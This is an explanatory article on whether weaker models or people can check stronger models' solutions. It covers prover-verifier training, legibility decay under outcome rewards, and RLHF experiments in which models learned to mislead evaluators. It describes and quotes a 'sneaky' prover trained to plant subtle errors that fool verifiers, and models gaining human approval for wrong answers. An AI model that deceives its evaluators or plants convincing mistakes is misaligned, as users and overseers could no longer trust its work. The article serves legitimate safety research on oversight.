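A person who can't follow an explanation might ask a smaller model that they trust to check it. Kirchner and colleagues instead used small models as stand-ins for people during training, hoping that solutions a small model can check will also be easier for people to check. A person still reads the solution in that case. Someone who accepts the small model's verdict without reading the solution needs a reason to believe the verdict.

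The person needs to know how often the checker accepts wrong solutions to similar problems from a writer as capable and persuasive as the one they are using, which high average accuracy doesn't establish. *Hard2Verify* gives reason not to assume that a weaker model can do the checking. The weaker verifiers approved nearly every step, and models that were better at solving hard mathematics problems tended to be better verifiers.

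The checker's mistakes should also be unlike the writer's. Lu and colleagues found that models accepted each other's wrong answers more readily when their solutions were more alike. Models gained most from checking the work of a different model family and least from checking their own. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work, but not their own. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, but its advice to choose a checker that "thinks differently" from the writer doesn't depend on how capable those models were.

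Asking the same checker again may add little. Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong solutions, and a user requires it to accept a solution three times in a row. If every wrong solution has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, only 0.8% will pass all three checks. But if a fifth of wrong solutions fool the checker every time, 20% will pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated calls on one answer are not independent, and that taking a majority vote can increase false acceptance if most wrong answers fool the verifier more than half the time. A reader's comment on Leike's later post *Alignment is not solved* raises the same worry about research as a whole. Human science corrects its mistakes partly because separate groups make different ones, which would happen less if a few closely related models did all the work.

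People can most easily trust an explanation when the checker is a short program that somebody can inspect, like the one that applies a list of pairs to 16 numbers. Nobody can inspect a neural network that way, so when the checker is one, the user has to rely on its track record, which, like a benchmark, covers only problems that people can grade. Leike wrote in January 2026 that people can still read and understand what models produce, and that many current safety methods depend on this. He expects this to remain true for an automated AI researcher of roughly human ability, but regards supervising systems beyond that level as an unsolved problem.

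## How does training make solutions harder to check?

The argument for trust assumes that the model writes explanations a reader can check, but the usual training methods do not reward this directly. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and a reward based on human ratings depends on whether the answer looks right to the raters. Experiments since 2024 suggest that training with either reward can make readers worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, although some of the best-known evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

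### Training for correct answers alone

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems using only an outcome reward. The model wrote ordinary solutions at first because they had already trained it lightly on mathematical text that included human-written proofs and derivations. It moved far from this starting point despite a small penalty for doing so. Its accuracy rose while its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length allowed.

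The reward did not penalize this drift. Solving the problem again in the same text may raise the chance of ending on the right number, and the extra length does not lower the reward unless the model runs out of space.

To find out how this affected readers, the researchers showed people solutions from the model at the start of training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps, along with solutions from models they had trained to be checkable. They took up to one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem from each version of the model. In each round, they excluded about a third of the problems because 128 attempts had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions.

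They divided these solutions at random among 75 contractors, giving each a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each version. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution, could not use scratch paper or a calculator, and had to guess if they ran out of time. The researchers asked them to be lenient about language and concentrate on the mathematics. Each contractor worked for at most four hours, which limited learning and fatigue, and never found out whether their judgements were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements across all the versions and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

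The contractors could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions from the model at the start of training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from later versions, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was largest on problems the model could not solve reliably, where a reader has most reason to check.

Because the samples were balanced, a change in how often the model was right cannot by itself explain the extra errors. But the error rate counts both incorrect solutions that were accepted and correct ones that were rejected, and these matter differently to a user. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and the error rate rose from 15% to 30%. If the contractors still accepted 85% of correct solutions but accepted 45% of incorrect ones, up from 15%, an accepted solution would be correct 65% of the time, down from 85%. If they instead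 still accepted only 15% of incorrect solutions but rejected 45% of correct ones, an accepted solution would be correct 79% of the time.

More time might have helped the contractors check solutions that were long but readable. It would have helped less with the unintelligible text from late in training.

### When the model does not need its written steps

Yu and colleagues found a different way that explanations can deteriorate. They trained small models that anyone can download on 40 kinds of puzzles and calculations that a program can grade. They used two measures to compare each model's reasoning before and after training.

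Sufficiency of reasoning compares a second model's answers with and without the question. The researchers used GPT-4o mini as the second model and first deleted the final answer from the reasoning. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ.

Causal importance of reasoning puts a number on how much the model's own answer changes when the researchers cut its reasoning short. Let T be the number of fragments in the reasoning, and let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it has to stop after the first k fragments. The score is

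CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1, ..., T,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts to write, every p_k is close to p_T and the score is close to zero.

In the main experiment, which used a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance fell on 19. Another model of similar size was an extreme case on a logic puzzle called futoshiki. The instructions it was given marked the place for reasoning with the words "reasoning process here". By the end of training, the model copied those words instead of writing any reasoning.

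Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without written steps, so they trained separate copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies did at least as well as the models that wrote out their reasoning, and their final accuracy averaged about 5 percentage points higher. On tasks where either score ended high, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. An outcome reward therefore seems to preserve useful steps when the model needs them to reach the answer, and to let them become less useful when it can answer without them.

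This would also explain why training sometimes improved the reasoning. Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably on the tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and the model's reasoning became longer and more detailed.

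In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on easier mathematics made solutions harder to judge. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. If a text solves a problem three times in clumsy prose, a person with 45 seconds might be unable to judge it, while GPT-4o mini might still get the answer from it. The starting points also differed, since Kirchner and colleagues' model already wrote readable solutions and solved many of the problems.

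Sufficiency is an imperfect measure of legibility in other ways too. A clear derivation of a wrong answer can score 1, so the score does not show whether a reader would notice the error. The measure may also penalise reasoning that a real reader could use. For example, "reverse each row, then remove the first column" is clear to someone who has the matrix but useless to a model that has not seen the question. Some of the 17 declines could therefore mean that the trained model had stopped restating the problem. This is probably not the whole explanation, because some of the reasoning in the published examples had become too vague to follow even with the question.

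Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they had a stronger model write worked solutions, as if teaching a student, for eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero. They trained the small model to imitate the steps, but not the final answers, before applying the outcome reward. Average sufficiency fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 without these examples, but ended at 0.45 to 0.5 with two or eight examples and at about 0.75 with 512. Accuracy also ended higher with more examples.

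The other remedy was to add the sufficiency score to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + α × sufficiency.

With α = 1, sufficiency and causal importance both rose, and final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Adding a reward for causal importance instead had a similar effect. A model could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the texts after removing any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained.

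The first remedy, good examples at the start, may delay the drift without preventing it. Kirchner and colleagues' baseline model had also learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and its text still became unintelligible after several thousand steps. Yu and colleagues used 20,000 examples per task in batches of 128, so a single pass takes only about 156 batches, though steps in the two studies are not directly comparable.

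### Reasoning that a weaker model cannot use

A strong model may also leave out steps that it does not need but a weaker reader does. Roytburg and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models for this. Each model attempted 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests, which gave 84,396 pieces of reasoning in total.

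Transfer utility measures how accurately a weaker model can finish a problem when given part of the reasoning that led to a correct answer. The reasoning is cut off at successive points, and the weaker model's accuracy is averaged over all of them. The two weak models used had about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. If a crucial step is missing, the weak model has to supply it and will often fail.

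The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but came eleventh in transfer utility. Accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39, on a scale where −1 means they always move in opposite directions and 0 means no relationship. This tendency is weak and has clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy and came first and third in transfer utility. The correlation between the models' overall rankings is only about −0.17.

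The comparison is also between finished models that differ in size, data and training method, so it does not isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers the way comparing one model before and after training would. The result is still consistent with the idea that this reward makes reasoning less useful to others.

Training models to be brief may be part of the reason their solutions are harder to check. Longer reasoning tended to have higher transfer utility, and Roytburg and colleagues link GPT-OSS-120B's low rank to training that favors condensed reasoning. A weak model may need steps that a short solution omits, and it has no deadline for reading them. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors, however, had little time and struggled with solutions that were too long.

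Roytburg and colleagues then tested whether transfer utility predicts how well weak models can check solutions. The weak models judged correct solutions and two kinds of incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect solutions contained the strong models' own mistakes. In the others, a larger model had inserted a wrong result partway through and carried it to the conclusion.

In mathematics, transfer utility correlated strongly with the checker's precision, the share of rejected solutions that are wrong. For the larger of the two weak models, the correlation was 0.90 with inserted errors and 0.87 with natural ones. Controlling for the length of the reasoning lowered these figures to 0.84 and 0.48. The checker also caught a larger share of the wrong solutions when transfer utility was high.

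The results on logic puzzles were more mixed. With inserted errors, transfer utility was again associated with higher precision (0.82), but not with catching more errors. More usable reasoning seemed to help the checker avoid rejecting correct solutions (completeness), but not avoid accepting incorrect ones (soundness).

For science questions, no positive relationship remained after the researchers controlled for length. They explain that the weak models lacked the facts needed to judge the reasoning, however thoroughly it set out the steps. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that checking helps less when a question depends on knowledge. All these correlations are based on at most a dozen models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

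### Is the reasoning of released models unreadable?

Jose (2025) reported reasoning closer to the gibberish in Kirchner and colleagues' baseline. An AI judge scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less readable text. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 on difficult science questions, and about a fifth of its texts scored 7 or more in the run that seems to have produced this average.

Part of this result disappeared when another researcher repeated the experiment with a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by a different company. The average score fell to 2.3, and no text scored above 5. This copy also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% compared with 36.6%, so the first copy was probably faulty. Jose found the new results convincing and accepted that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims. Much of DeepSeek-R1's apparent illegibility therefore came from how one company ran the model,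 not from how its developers had trained it.

Other models also produce strange text. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether such passages help the model reach its answer or are a useless habit that training didn't remove. But Emmons and colleagues found that the reasoning of five models was almost always easy to read.

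### Training for human approval

Training on people's judgments may not make solutions easier to check, even though people dislike text they cannot follow. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of three openly available reward models, including one that grades individual steps, had almost no correlation with transfer utility.

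A greater danger is that people approve answers containing mistakes they cannot see. If the reward model learns to predict their approval, training can make such mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two models of about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems it was given.

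The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions.

For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming problems, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. These tests imitated the simple ones that the students tended to write.

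| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

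Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty do not explain why those rates rose. In the second case, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The increase makes acceptance weaker evidence that a program is correct. Even if the students had accepted every correct program, their acceptance would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by only 1/0.296, or 3.4, before training and 1/0.479, or 2.1, afterwards.

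The programs had also become harder to read. Incorrect ones contained fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and had more complicated branching. The students could not easily follow the logic and had to rely on their own tests, which the incorrect programs often passed. In one published example, the model wrote a faulty program both before and after training. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The later program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless.

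### Flaws in the approval experiment

Wen and colleagues presented these effects as the result of ordinary training methods. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagree. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500. They estimate that this left out the information needed to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

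Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the other changes but removed most of the story again, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall. The missing text therefore accounts for much of the difference between the two studies, but the other changes may have mattered too.

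According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human raters often cannot check a long document either. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that has not seen the story. It is less convincing for the model in training, which had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could improve mainly by sounding persuasive.

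The programming result has a similar weakness. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit favors dense code whether or not anyone judges it, so the reward may not have caused the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with people.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained this way. This result is poor evidence of how often the same thing happens in ordinary training, where the model and the reward model can usually see the whole task. It is most relevant where raters cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Chandna and colleagues agree that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in released products trained on user feedback.

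### Small models and hidden reasoning

Most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than those people now rely on. Yu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while the largest generally improved in sufficiency during training. The problem may therefore shrink as models grow. However, if steps decay when a model doesn't need to write them down, a more capable model could omit more of them, because it can do more of the work without writing. The models in these experiments were too small to show which effect would be stronger in a current model.

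Outsiders can't easily study how training affects a model's reasoning when the company that built it releases only summaries of that reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study for this reason. A summary can be fluent even when the original text is garbled or incomplete, so its readability is little evidence of what training has done to the reasoning.

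Outside researchers can test the explanations that users receive even when a model's reasoning is hidden. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they can give readers a mix of correct and incorrect explanations and count the readers' errors. But to learn whether a new training method has made the underlying reasoning harder to check, they need the original reasoning text from before and after training, which only the developers of these models have.

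## How can a model be trained to write checkable solutions?

An outcome reward gives a clear solution and an unreadable one the same score if both end in the right answer. To favor clear solutions, training can add a checker and reward the model when the checker accepts its solutions. A fixed checker would not work for long, because a capable model could learn which wrong solutions the checker accepts. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the model and the checker together, as opponents in a game.

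Each problem in the game is a yes-or-no question. The prover sends the verifier one message, and the verifier then answers. The verifier scores well by answering correctly, while the prover scores well whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. If the right answer is yes, the prover gains by sending evidence that the verifier can confirm. If the right answer is no, the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier, so the verifier has to learn which messages to disregard.

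In one experiment, a small image contained a single plus sign, either blue or red, and the prover always argued that it was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image. During training, the two networks learned to communicate by sending positions, without instructions to do so. When the plus was blue, the prover sent its position, and the verifier looked there and answered yes. When the plus was red, the prover sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier answered no.

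A verifier can be accurate during training without really checking the prover's messages, because it may have learned to spot some accidental difference in the messages the prover sends when bluffing. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier, kept training the prover against it, and searched directly for messages that would fool it. The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. A second verifier, trained only with a prover that always helped, had not learned from honest explanations to reject dishonest ones, and it accepted every false claim under the same attacks. (The tables call these rejection rates precision, but the captions call them specificity, and only specificity can be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.)

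### Which player commits first

The strategies that the players learn in training depend on which player has to adapt to the other. Anil and colleagues show this with a small example. A hidden value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover argues that it is 1. The prover can either reveal the value or send the same empty message every time. Its loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the verifier assigns to the value being 1.

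Suppose the prover commits first and chooses to reveal the value. The verifier adapts by trusting the messages, so q is, say, 99% when the value is 1 and 1% when it is 0. The prover's average loss is then ½(−log₂ 0.99) + ½(−log₂ 0.01), or about 3.3. If the prover commits to the empty message instead, the verifier can only guess, so q is always 50% and the loss is 1. The prover therefore does better by revealing nothing.

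Now suppose the verifier commits first, to a q of 99% after the message "1" and 1% after anything else. The prover still loses 3.3 on average by revealing the value, but it now loses 6.6 by sending the empty message.

| | Prover's loss if it reveals the value | Prover's loss if it sends an empty message |
|---|---|---|
| **Prover commits first** | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| **Verifier commits first** | 3.3 | 6.6 |

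(In the original proof the verifier is certain instead of 99% sure, which makes the loss from revealing infinite.) Anil and colleagues call the first outcome "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people give up finding the truth.

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The game is in equilibrium when the follower's strategy is the best response to the leader's, and the leader cannot do better given how the follower would respond. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier leads, and must choose its strategy before it sees the problem, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If the verifier sees the problem first, it can choose to always say yes or always say no, whichever is right, and it learns nothing about checking. If both players choose at once, a complete and sound protocol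 is still an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can establish communication by changing its strategy alone.

### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to grade-school math problems, which have many possible answers. In the yes-or-no game, the truth determines whether the prover is helping or deceiving. A math problem always has both correct and incorrect answers, so the researchers use a single language model as the prover and instruct it at the start to be helpful or sneaky. For the sneaky role, they present the task as a study aid and tell the model to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. They also tell it to expect negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

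The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and the other for training the prover, so that the two models never train on the same problem. The collection was GSM8K with 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT had generated.
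2. Train the verifier to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using equal numbers of each. In the first round, all the solutions come from the prover as it was before the game.
3. Train the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning. For each problem, pick one of the two roles at random. Reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that it scores highly.
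4. Stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Add solutions from the new prover to the verifier's training data and return to step 2, with fresh copies of both original models.

Only the collection of solutions carries over from one round to the next. OpenAI explains that this forces the sneaky prover to keep changing its approach, because the tricks that fooled one verifier appear among the incorrect solutions that the next one learns from. Each verifier starts afresh and can learn about old tricks only from this collection, so solutions from every earlier round stay in the mixture in equal shares. The training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer find convincing incorrect solutions.

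The verifier learns by comparison. It gives each solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any number. For a correct solution z₁ and an incorrect solution z₂ to the same problem, its estimate of the probability that z₁ is the correct one is

σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Training pushes this probability towards 1. For example, if the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one scores 0, the probability is 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a small extra term keeps the scores near zero.

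Steps 2 and 3 need a ground truth label for every problem, so the method is hardest to apply where people most need it, on problems whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many kinds of labelled problem would also write checkable solutions to unlabelled ones, but they used only one kind and did not test this. They also point out that some correct judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

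### The two objectives and what equilibrium guarantees

The theory behind the loop uses the verdict v and the correctness function C from the definitions of completeness and soundness. Let h(x) be the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and s(x) the sneaky prover's. The verifier maximizes

R_V = −½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), C(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), C(x, s(x)))],

where E is the average over problems and l is a penalty that is zero if v equals C and positive otherwise. The prover maximizes

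R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), C(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − C(x, s(x)))].

The second input to r is 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise. The reward r must be higher for any solution that suits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, it must increase with the verdict.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they form an equilibrium with some sneaky prover in the game where the verifier commits first. They assume that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

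One direction of the proof starts from a complete and sound pair and shows that no player can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover already has the highest possible reward, because its solutions are always correct and fully accepted. The sneaky prover gets a verdict of 0 for every incorrect solution and would earn even less for a correct one. The verifier's penalty is already zero.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium, where the verifier's penalty must be zero because it could have committed to a perfect classifier. If the helpful prover were wrong about some problem, it would gain by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier did not fully accept one of the helpful prover's correct solutions, its penalty would be positive. If any incorrect solution had a verdict above 0, the sneaky prover would gain by submitting it, again making the verifier's penalty positive.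 Each case contradicts the equilibrium, so the pair must be complete and sound.

The theorem describes an ideal result of training but does not show that a weak verifier can reach it. The proof assumes that the verifier could classify every solution perfectly. A small language model may be unable to do this, however long the game continues. If its penalty cannot reach zero, the argument above no longer applies, and the verifier with the lowest average penalty could be one that a prover can fool every time on a few rare problems.

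The theory's other assumptions also fail in practice. A language model writes its solutions partly at random and can represent only some of the possible functions. Training adjusts one player at a time and is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. In the theory, the verifier's strategy accounts for how the prover will respond, but during training the verifier learns only from tricks that earlier provers have tried.

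Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found a related weakness in the original game. Anil and colleagues' result holds when the prover's message is a fixed function of the problem and the verifier randomizes only among fixed rules. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without such restrictions, an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. Their version makes the two coincide again by scoring both players on the worst case instead of the average. They acknowledge that minimizing a worst-case loss is much harder in practice.

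### Rewarding the prover

Many rewards meet the theorem's two conditions, but the one that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues, signed relative convincingness, breaks the first. The prover writes several solutions to a problem in the same role, and the verifier scores them. The researchers centre the scores by subtracting their average. Any solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution above the average gets its centred score if it suits the role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't.

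Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5, and the first and third are correct. The last column of the table shows the rewards under an alternative called correctness-gated convincingness, where the reward is the verifier's score if the solution suits the prover's role and −2 if it does not.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Centred score | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward |
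|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2, incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 3, correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 4, incorrect | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

Under the signed relative reward, the correct third solution gets a lower reward than the incorrect second one. The helpful prover cannot get a good reward for a correct answer unless the verifier also gives the solution a high score. If the sneaky prover had written the same four solutions, its rewards would be −1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1, so it would get a positive reward only for the incorrect solution that scored above average.

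The correctness-gated reward led to worse training, even though it follows the theory more closely and seems more sensible, since it never scores a convincing mistake above an unconvincing correct answer. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slow to learn to make them convincing. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier fell between the first and third rounds and began to rise only from the fifth.

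Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier was learning to recognise style. Most of the helpful prover's solutions are correct and most of the sneaky prover's are incorrect. If the two also write in noticeably different styles, a verifier can do well in training by working out which role produced a solution, without checking any mathematics. That training would do little to help it catch a wrong solution written in the helpful style. This is the "tell" that Anil and colleagues worried about.

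To test the idea, the researchers trained a very small model to guess from a solution which role had written it. They measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. With the signed relative reward, the figure was close to 100% by the end of the first round but stayed near 50% throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart in every round. The signed relative reward probably helps because the sneaky prover gets no reward for an unconvincing incorrect solution, so training is less likely to push it quickly into writing incorrect solutions in a style that the verifier already scores low. The evidence is only a correlation, and the researchers concede that they may not have found the best settings for the correctness-gated reward.

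### How hard the verifier became to fool

Within each round, both provers' solutions became more convincing to the verifier. From one round to the next, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to produce convincing incorrect solutions. This alone does not show that the verifier had improved, because the helpful and sneaky provers are one model, and training in one role might have interfered with the other.

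Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. One used the signed relative reward, another used the correctness-gated reward, and a third maximized the verifier's score alone. The researchers counted the steps each attacker needed to succeed. The first two succeeded when 95% of their solutions were incorrect and those incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third succeeded when fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct.

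The number of steps generally increased over five rounds of training, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. With a thousandth, two of the attacks worked until round 4. A longer attack might have succeeded in either case. The researchers did not try methods that other work has used to break language models, such as searching for unusual strings of text, and they describe their tests as far from complete.

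They also measured how well the verifier could choose among the helpful prover's solutions. For each problem, they took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. The verifier chose correctly more often in later rounds. Balancing the samples matters because the helpful prover also became more accurate, which would have made choosing easier even for a verifier that had not improved.

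The two roles may not be necessary for robustness. In another experiment, the prover had no assigned role, and its reward was the verifier's score whether its solutions were right or wrong. Over time it learned to write convincing wrong solutions, which were added to the next verifier's training data. Verifiers trained this way also tended to become harder to fool with the same attack, but did not always resist the other two. A small, flawed test found no significant change in how accurately people judged the solutions. If a verifier can become more robust without solutions becoming easier for people to check, robustness alone is a poor sign of legibility to humans.

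### Human readers

The main test used the contractors who had found the correctness-only model's solutions increasingly hard to judge within 45 seconds. In later rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did about as well as with solutions the model had written before the game, and the helpful prover's own accuracy had risen about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone.

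The contractors' accuracy rose during training but only back to about its starting level, so solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to judge than the originals. The game made the model better at mathematics without the usual loss of legibility, but the final solutions were no easier to check than the originals. The comparison between rounds is slightly uneven, because the problems that the researchers had to exclude would have changed as the prover improved.

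It is still surprising that legibility to small models seemed to transfer to people, and Kirchner and colleagues say they were surprised too. Nobody trained the model on human judgements, and a small language model need not find the same things easy or difficult as a person does. But the study used grade-school problems, which are easy and have solutions that follow a standard pattern. The contractors also worked in haste, so the study does not show whether training helps people who have time to work through a solution carefully.

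The solutions in this test came from the helpful prover, not the sneaky one, so the improvement applies only to errors that were not designed to mislead. Soundness also requires readers to reject deliberately convincing errors, and the evidence about those is weaker.

### Subtler errors

Sneaky solutions from early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes. In one published example, John takes three exams in a total of 3 hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, so the third takes 180 − 135 = 45 minutes. The sneaky solution contained three arithmetic errors: 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150, and 150 − 110 = 33.

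One solution from round 3, for example, contains a single error. In the problem, Tom and Jerry are painting rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the cost equally. The solution adds the areas correctly but then writes that 1,150/400 = 3.25, which it rounds up to 4 gallons. The later steps follow correctly from that number, and it concludes that each of them pays $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and pay $75 each.

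Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small portions of sneaky solutions to see whether this pattern was general. The lowest score in each solution stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still find a flaw somewhere. The average score rose from round to round because more of the surrounding text was sound.

The flaws may also have become harder for people to find, but this is less certain. The paper's abstract reports that human accuracy on sneaky solutions fell during training, but this result comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute for each solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue or loss of interest could have lowered their accuracy even if the solutions had not changed, while practice could have raised it and hidden some of the increase in difficulty. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and guarded against them in the main test, but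 they did not repeat the sneaky comparison there.

If the trend is real, a sneaky prover could supply realistic errors for training models that criticise other models' work, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest. But the method deliberately trains a strong model to mislead a weaker one, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that models trained this way could also become better at manipulating people.

### Shawna's father in successive rounds

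OpenAI published solutions from several stages of training to a problem in which Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before the game, the model wrote that Shawna is 3² = 9 years old and her father is 9 × 5 = 45. This is correct but hard to compare with the question, because 3² does not show that one 3 is Aliya's age and the other is the number it is multiplied by to get Shawna's.

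After the first round, the helpful prover quoted each fact from the problem description before using it, then calculated 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. By the fifth round it had dropped phrases such as "from the problem description", but it still wrote that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya before giving the multiplication, and did the same for the father. A reader can check each relationship against the question and each multiplication separately.

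The wrong answer of 36 comes from the first-round sneaky prover, whose solution nearly matches the helpful one until the false multiplication at the end. The wrong answer of 75 comes from the third-round sneaky prover, which did the arithmetic correctly but used the father's multiplier for Shawna's age. We would expect this if the verifier had learned to catch false multiplications and the sneaky prover had switched to misreading the question. However, these are single examples that the researchers chose to publish, and the paint example shows that arithmetic errors could still score highly in round 3.

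### How strong the verifier should be

Training worked similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, the prover's accuracy was poor, and its text degenerated. One of its solutions to the Shawna problem repeats phrases about "useful notations", turns the ages into money, writes that 3 × 5 = 190, and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". A verifier this weak may be unable to check even simple mathematics, in which case training does not reward the prover for writing checkable solutions.

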